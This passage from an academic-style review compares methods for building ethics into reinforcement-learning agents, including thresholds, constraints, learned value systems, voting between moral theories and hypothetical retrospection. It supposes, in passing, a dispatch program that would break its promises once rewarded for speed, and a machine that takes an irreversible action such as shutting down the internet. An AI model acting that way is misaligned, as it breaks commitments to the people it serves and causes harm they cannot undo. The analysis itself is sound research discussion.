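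With a threshold of 2.9, Y and Z tie ethically if Y's ethical score is 2.99, so the planner chooses Y. If Y's ethical score is 2, he chooses Z. The threshold prevents him from giving up a much higher individual score for moral gains beyond 2.9, but he would still choose Z over a policy with an ethical score of 2.89 and an individual score of a million. A threshold is therefore most convincing where a small difference matters morally, as it might between the last safe dose of a drug and the first dangerous one.

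A cap can also produce ties between a dominated policy and the one that dominates it. This happens when both policies meet the threshold and have the same individual score, but one is ethically better. If the planner uses the uncapped ethical score as a final tie-break, the policy he chooses is always Pareto-optimal.

Thresholds can select policies that no weighted sum selects. For example, the minimum discussed earlier, three timely arrivals a month for each village, selects C. This supports Vamplew and his co-authors' case for non-linear rules.

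A constraint works in a similar way. The planner maximises the individual score among policies whose ethical score is at least $t$. The difference shows when no policy qualifies. With $t=3.5$, none of X, Y and Z meets the constraint, so it gives the planner no answer. A thresholded order selects Z, which comes closest. These are the results of each rule for the two versions of Y:

| Rule | Choice if Y is (7, 2) | Choice if Y is (7, 2.99) |
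|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with an ethical weight of 4 | Z | Y |
| Lexical priority for the ethical score | Z | Z |
| Threshold of 2.9, then the individual score | Z | Y |
| Threshold of 3.5, then the individual score | Z | Z |
| Constraint of at least 3.5 | none | none |

The weighted sum in the last column fails the standard of ethical embedding because it no longer selects the ethical-optimal policy. But someone who thinks 0.01 of an ethical point isn't worth 3 individual points will consider Y the better choice. A weight too small to guarantee ethical optimality may still be consistent with a reasonable moral view.

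Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that constrained decision processes can't express an ordering of objectives like theirs. In a known environment, a planner could imitate that ordering by setting the constraint at the highest achievable ethical score, which is 3 here. But the planner would have to calculate that maximum first and recalculate it whenever the options changed.

A constraint on average scores also lets an agent offset bad runs with good ones, as do the average limits on violations in the Craftax experiments. To prevent this, a planner has to apply the constraint to every run.

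### Who decides what counts as ethical

All of these methods start from a moral objective that someone has already chosen. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues separate which moral theory a machine should follow from how to make it follow that theory, and they address only the latter. "Ethical-optimal" therefore means optimal by the designer's specification. If that specification counted only arrivals in the second village, a large enough weight would guarantee that the ambulance neglected the first.

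They also exclude values whose norms contradict each other. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they argue that a true moral dilemma has good arguments for every solution, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This may be right about true dilemmas, but many conflicts between norms have a better and a worse answer. For example, a promise to a patient with a broken wrist can conflict with a duty to someone whose heart has stopped, and few people would think the arguments on both sides equally good.

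In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 master's thesis, Lisa Dargasz objects more generally that a designer who uses rewards to represent morality presupposes consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether every moral theory can be put in consequentialist form. Systems that filter actions through fixed rules have the opposite problem, because they presuppose a theory based on duties.

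The charge isn't quite fair to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose normative reward penalises a prohibited action regardless of its results. But the reward still adds up violations. If an agent couldn't avoid every violation, it would break one promise to avoid breaking two later, which many defenders of strict duties would reject.

Dargasz also objects that rewards settle moral conflicts without anyone explicitly deciding them. In her example, a delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge. It might push off people standing on the bridge, and people who have fallen into the water drown unless it rescues them. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 10 for pushing someone off and a reward of 4 for each rescue, and rushing across carries a 50% risk of pushing someone off. The expected penalty for rushing is then 5. If the people in the water would drown while the robot waited, it waits when one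 person is drowning and rushes when two are, though the designer may never have considered either case.

Her alternative is an agent that learns reasons. Each reason is a rule that links a morally relevant fact to an obligation. For example, if someone is in the water, the agent must rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off. When the agent can't meet both obligations, a priority order determines which one prevails. The agent learns its reasons and their order from a "moral judge", which might be a group of people with a stake in the system. After a mistake, the judge tells the agent which reason it overlooked or ranked too low. Separate components then make the agent act on its obligations. One can block actions that would push someone off the bridge, and another learns how to carry out a rescue.

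Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, with a rule-based program as the judge. The agent learned its obligations from the judge's feedback and acted on them. This shows the design can work, but learning from a program that always applies the same rules is much easier than learning from a group of people who disagree.

Dargasz's approach still needs moral assumptions, since the judge has to know which reasons matter. Its advantage is that people can inspect the agent's reasons and correct them one at a time, whereas someone the agent has hurt can't learn from a weight of 7 why it acted as it did. People can also inspect the ordered values of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, but the designer has to supply the whole order in advance, while Dargasz's agent can learn it from cases.

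A fixed priority between reasons also has the same weakness as lexical priority between scores. An agent that always ranks rescue above not pushing people would risk drowning someone on the bridge for a 1% chance of saving someone in the water. Dargasz discusses this neglect of probabilities and suggests that future work could use expected outcomes to help set the priorities. An ambulance service could instead describe the facts in more detail, so that a promise to a patient with a minor injury is a weaker reason than a promise to one who is bleeding heavily. Each added distinction would give the judge more cases to decide.

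## Human judgement and rival moral theories as ways to choose

Designers who commit to a weight, a threshold or an order of priority before computing the Pareto front don't yet know which policies are available. They could instead compute the front first and let people choose from it. Analysts did this in research on donated livers in the United States, which Wang contrasted with the self-driving car.

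### Choosing from a plotted front

Livers are scarce, and nearly 1,200 people died in 2021 while waiting for one, according to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests Fixes for Persistent Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplants*. If hospitals share livers only within a region, patients in some regions have to become much sicker than patients elsewhere before they receive one. Sharing over longer distances can reduce this difference, but the organs then spend longer in transit.

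Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compare policies on both kinds of result. Their measures of efficiency include deaths, the average distance a liver travels and the share of livers flown. For fairness, they look at how ill the typical patient is at transplant and how much this varies from place to place. Plotting one measure against another gives a trade-off curve. The curve shows how much further livers would have to travel to make access more equal, but not whether the extra distance is worth it.

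The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which the US government created in 1984, makes that decision. A federal rule from 1998 limits which points it can pick, because its policies must not depend on where a patient lives. According to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*, the network replaced its eleven regions in February 2020 with "acuity circles", which are concentric circles around the donor's hospital. Critics objected that the circles don't account for population. A circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia covers the whole mid-Atlantic region, while a circle of the same size around Salt Lake City covers mostly thinly populated land.

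Researchers later concluded that a different rule, which would equalise the ratio of donors to waiting patients across regions, would achieve geographic equity with a smaller loss of efficiency (Medical Xpress, 2023). Such a rule can't appear on a plotted Pareto front unless someone thinks of simulating it.

The network has been overhauling its rules for all organs since 2018. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a tool that combines simulation, machine learning and optimisation to let policymakers explore the front interactively instead of looking at a fixed list of options. The network now allocates donor lungs under a policy that the tool's developers helped to design. Simulations projected that this policy would reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20%.

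Projections can be wrong when hospitals respond to a new rule. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* gives an example from heart allocation. In 2018 the network changed its rules to help patients at high risk of dying on the waiting list, including those on temporary mechanical heart support. Use of that support has since increased, but by different amounts at different centres, which may have made access less equal. Simulating a policy as if doctors will go on treating patients as before can wrongly place it on the Pareto front.

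Even with perfect forecasts, somebody needs the authority to choose. The people affected could vote, but if the first village has more residents than the second, a vote could easily select A. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* denies that public preferences alone can settle such questions, and discusses the ethicist Robert Veatch's proposal to rank principles of justice above maximising benefit. *Ethics-by-design* (2022) recommends combining ethical theory, data modelling and the views of stakeholders. This is sensible, but it leaves open what to do when the theory and the stakeholders disagree.

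A front may also be too large for anyone to survey, especially when there are many objectives. Analysts then have to show a selection, and how they make it can decide the result. For example, if they use weighted sums to find policies and M is unavailable, their selection will not include C.

### Learning people's value systems

A program can ask people to compare two courses of events at a time, instead of showing them the whole front, and work out from their answers which policy would suit them. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) develop such a method in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people in a society largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it, so they represent a person's value system as a list of weights.

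For each pair, the program asks which course of events does better on each value separately, and which the person prefers overall. The answers about separate values teach it a reward for each value, and the overall answers teach it the weights. If $R(\tau)$ is the weighted total of rewards in a course of events $\tau$, the program assumes that the person prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability

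$$P(\tau\succ\tau')=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)}+e^{R(\tau')}}.$$

A lead of one point gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

The program also sorts people into groups. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, adjusts the weights and rewards to fit the answers better, and repeats both steps. It optimizes for both accurate predictions and distinct groups. Meanwhile, it learns a policy for each group and asks further questions about the courses of events these policies produce.

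Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two small simulated problems. They adapted one from a 2025 model by Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, in which firefighters must rescue people from a burning building and put out the fire. Its two values are professionalism, which means following best practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. The other is the self-driving car problem from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' work on ordered values. In place of people, they used 15 simulated agents with five different value systems in the firefighter problem, and 28 agents with fourteen in the car problem. The table gives the share of new comparisons on which a group's weights agreed with its members' answers, averaged over ten runs.

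| Method | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Earlier method that learns from questions but doesn't form groups itself | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Earlier method that forms groups but asks no further questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |

The new method usually found four groups of firefighters, one fewer than the true number, and four to six groups for the car. In the firefighter problem, only about 47% of the groups' policies lay exactly on the true Pareto front, although the others were close to it. The method can select a dominated policy because a policy that is optimal for slightly mistaken rewards may not be optimal for the real ones.

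These agents were easy to learn from because each had fixed weights, which real people may not have. Suppose a planner prefers C to both A and B, and the program already knows how many arrivals each policy achieves. The weights that best fit his answers are 0.5 for each village, but even with those weights the formula gives each answer only a 38% chance. The policy the program learned for him would be A, B or a mixture of the two, never C.

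The program can also record only three answers: a preference for one option, a preference for the other, or indifference. Suppose a resident can't rank A and B, and still can't after A improves from (10, 1) to (12, 1). If the program records both answers as indifference, the best-fitting weight for the first village is about 0.47, which implies a slight preference for B over A that he doesn't have. If an interviewer insists on a choice and he picks A arbitrarily, the program will record a preference for A. A fourth answer, "I can't rank these", would distinguish such cases from indifference and preference, but a method based on one list of weights per person couldn't represent it.

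Watching what people do is even less informative, because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If a service always chooses A over B, we can infer only that its weight for the first village is at least 0.5, if it uses weights at all.

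A separate policy for each group works well if everyone has a personal assistant, but the villages share one ambulance. Even if a perfect method showed that one group favours A and another favours B, somebody would still have to choose between them.

### Votes between moral theories

People who disagree about a policy often disagree about morality itself. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) uses several moral theories together to choose a machine's actions. Each theory has a credence, which the designer might set from his own beliefs or from a survey. Weighting the theories' scores by credence and adding them up would make the result depend on the units in which each theory is scored. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want a theory's influence to depend only on its credence, a principle they call proportional say.

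The first method, Nash voting, represents each theory with a separate learning program. Every program gets the same budget of votes, which it can use for or against any action at any step. The machine multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to use its votes to get the best results by its own theory.

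They tested this on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the machine intervenes. In one version, it can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley but harms him, or it can switch the trolley to a track with two people on it. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the machine causes, and it treats pushing the man as especially bad. If five people are on the main track, the scores are as follows:

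| | Push the man | Switch tracks | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting never chose switching, even though it is an obvious compromise. Each program put its whole voting budget behind its own favourite option, so the option favoured by the theory with the higher credence always won. The number of people on the track made no difference, at least when the machine faced only one decision. When it faced two in a row, the programs sometimes saved votes in case more was at stake in the second.

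Their second method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes directly from the scores. Let $C_i$ be the credence of theory $i$, $Q_i(a)$ its score for action $a$, $\mu_i$ its average score across the available actions and $\sigma_i$ a measure of how widely its scores typically spread. The machine takes the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

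If this trolley case is the only decision the machine will ever face, both theories' scores have the same spread, about 1.7. Switching then has the highest total whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%.

The spread also depends on which other cases the machine might encounter. In the trolley problem, switching harms one person and doing nothing harms $X$ people. Utilitarianism scores these options −1 and $-X$, and deontology scores them −1 and 0. Suppose each theory has a credence of 50% and the machine meets many such cases. If $X$ is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, the machine switches when $X$ is above about 6.2. If the range is 1 to 100, it switches only when $X$ is above about 58. With ten people at risk, the machine would therefore save them under the first range but not the second, even though the theories and credences are the same.

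Adding an option that both theories rank last can also change the result. In another version, the machine can trigger a "doomsday" that utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10. Suppose $X$ is 5, this is the only decision, and utilitarianism has a credence of 60%. The machine switches if doomsday is not an option, but does nothing if it is, because the utilitarian difference between one and five victims is small compared with the doomsday score. Utilitarianism would then need a credence of about 89% for the machine to switch. Removing dominated options before the vote would fix this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend the remedy to more complicated ones.

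Unlike Szabo and Modgil's method, in which credences shift, variance voting never selects an action that every theory ranks below another. Once training settles, variance voting maximises a weighted sum of the theories' scores with positive weights, so its policy is Pareto-optimal by those scores. For the same reason, it can never choose a policy like C when that policy is unsupported. Training may not settle, however, and Ecoffet and Lehman give an example where it cannot. They suspect, but do not prove, that Nash voting can select dominated actions, because competing programs may reach a result that is worse for all of them.

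A machine could choose by lottery, picking a moral theory at random with probabilities equal to its credences and doing what that theory recommends. This might seem fairer than a vote, but the machine could take an irreversible action on the basis of a very improbable theory. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% recommended shutting down the internet forever, a machine that drew a new theory at every step would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand steps.

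Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments used tiny grid worlds and one training run for each variant, so they mainly illustrate how the methods work. Wang's ensemble of scorers would report a hard choice when its members disagreed, whereas both voting methods always produce a decision. A guaranteed decision is useful when a machine has to act quickly, but a narrow win in such a vote gives the losing side little reason to accept the result.

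### Looking back from each possible outcome

Kolker and colleagues instead use the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection. Before deciding, one imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was defensible given what one knew at the time. In their example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. The company could later reproach itself for making the beauty product, because it missed the chance to save people, but not for trying the drug and failing, because the risk was reasonable.

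Their planner compares each outcome of a policy with the outcomes of alternative policies. An outcome is open to objection under a moral theory if, by that theory, an alternative policy both led to a better outcome and had better prospects. A policy's "non-acceptability" is the probability that it ends in an outcome open to objection under a given theory, summed over all the theories. The planner picks the policy with the lowest total.

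In the insulin case, Hal can either wait two hours for a delivery, with a 60% risk of dying each hour, or steal insulin from Carla. The two moral theories are utilitarianism and one that forbids theft absolutely.

| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Does utilitarianism object? | Does the ban on theft object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | no | no |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | yes | no |
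| Steal | both live | 0.60 | no | yes |
| Steal | Hal dies | 0.15 | no | yes |
| Steal | Carla dies | 0.15 | no | yes |
| Steal | both die | 0.10 | no | yes |

Utilitarianism never objects to stealing, because stealing has the better expected result. It objects to waiting whenever Hal dies, because both might have lived if he had stolen. The ban objects to every outcome of stealing. Waiting therefore has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing 1, so Hal should wait. (Kolker and colleagues' formula, taken literally, counts each objection from each alternative outcome separately. This would give stealing 3, since waiting can unfold in three ways, but would not change the choice.)

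With these two theories, obeying an absolute ban never scores worse than breaking it. Breaking it always scores 1, and obeying it scores at most 1, even if that means certain death for thousands of people. Stakeholders can avoid this by ranking the theories. If utilitarianism ranks first, its preference for stealing blocks objections based on the ban, so stealing scores 0 and Hal should steal.

Kolker and colleagues also tested a larger version, in which time passes in ten-minute steps and Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin. He has to go to Carla's house, with a 20% risk of arrest, and search for the insulin. He may leave money for it. Hal's welfare and Carla's now count as separate theories. With equal ranks, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the ban raised the non-acceptability to 0.237, but the planner still chose stealing. When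 a modified ban allowed theft with compensation, Hal left the larger payment and the non-acceptability fell to 0.147.

The ban on theft was equally absolute in both versions, but it was decisive only in the smaller one, probably because it applies only to outcomes in which a theft takes place. The ban added 0.128, the chance that Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). In most of the other outcomes, he dies before he can steal anything. His likely death is a poor reason to give the ban less weight.

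The larger problem had 286 combinations of situation and time, and the planner solved it in less than a tenth of a second. But the number of ways a policy can unfold may grow exponentially with its length, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

The planner discards policies that are dominated on expected scores before it compares the rest, so it never selects one. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the policy their procedure would rank best may not be on the front. To see how this can happen, suppose a rescue service can respond to an accident in three ways, and one theory counts lives saved while another forbids breaking promises.

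| Response | Lives saved | Expected number | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a promise | 10 for certain | 10 | 1 |
| Keep it and take the safe road | 9 for certain | 9 | 1 |
| Keep it and take the risky road | 10 with probability 0.8, otherwise none | 8 | 0.2 |

The safe road dominates the risky one because both keep the promise and the safe road saves more people on average. But the safe road always saves one person fewer than breaking the promise would, so it is always open to objection, while the risky road is open to objection only when it fails. Retrospection would therefore lead the planner to choose the risky road if it had not already been discarded. The procedure measures how often there will be something to regret but not how much, so losing one life counts the same as losing ten. Discarding dominated policies hides this flaw in the example but does not correct it.

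### Judging an agent's dispositions

All these methods judge what a policy does or brings about. In their roadmap for virtuous reinforcement learning, Ghasemi and Crowley propose judging an agent's dispositions instead, meaning habits that stay stable when its circumstances change. Two dispatch programs might keep every promise during a month of testing and have the same value vectors for that month. If one would break promises once it was rewarded for faster arrivals, the other is more trustworthy.

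This addresses a weakness of value vectors, which describe performance in one environment. But a stable habit isn't necessarily a good one, since a program that favoured the first village in every situation would be perfectly reliable. Someone still has to decide which dispositions are virtues and how to balance them when they conflict, as honesty and kindness sometimes do. Judging by dispositions can also favour a dominated policy, such as D if keeping promises reliably matters most.

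No one has tested whether training can produce such habits in a machine, or whether the habits would last in unfamiliar surroundings. Ghasemi and Crowley's later experiments with Singh examined how agents behaved in individual episodes, but those agents played the same game throughout, so the results don't show how they would behave if the rules or incentives changed.

Retrospection also looks at single outcomes, as Deschamps and colleagues advise when every run has to go well. Variance voting and the learned value systems still rely on weighted sums, which don't account for how unequal M's months are. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave value systems that are non-linear or vary with context to future research.
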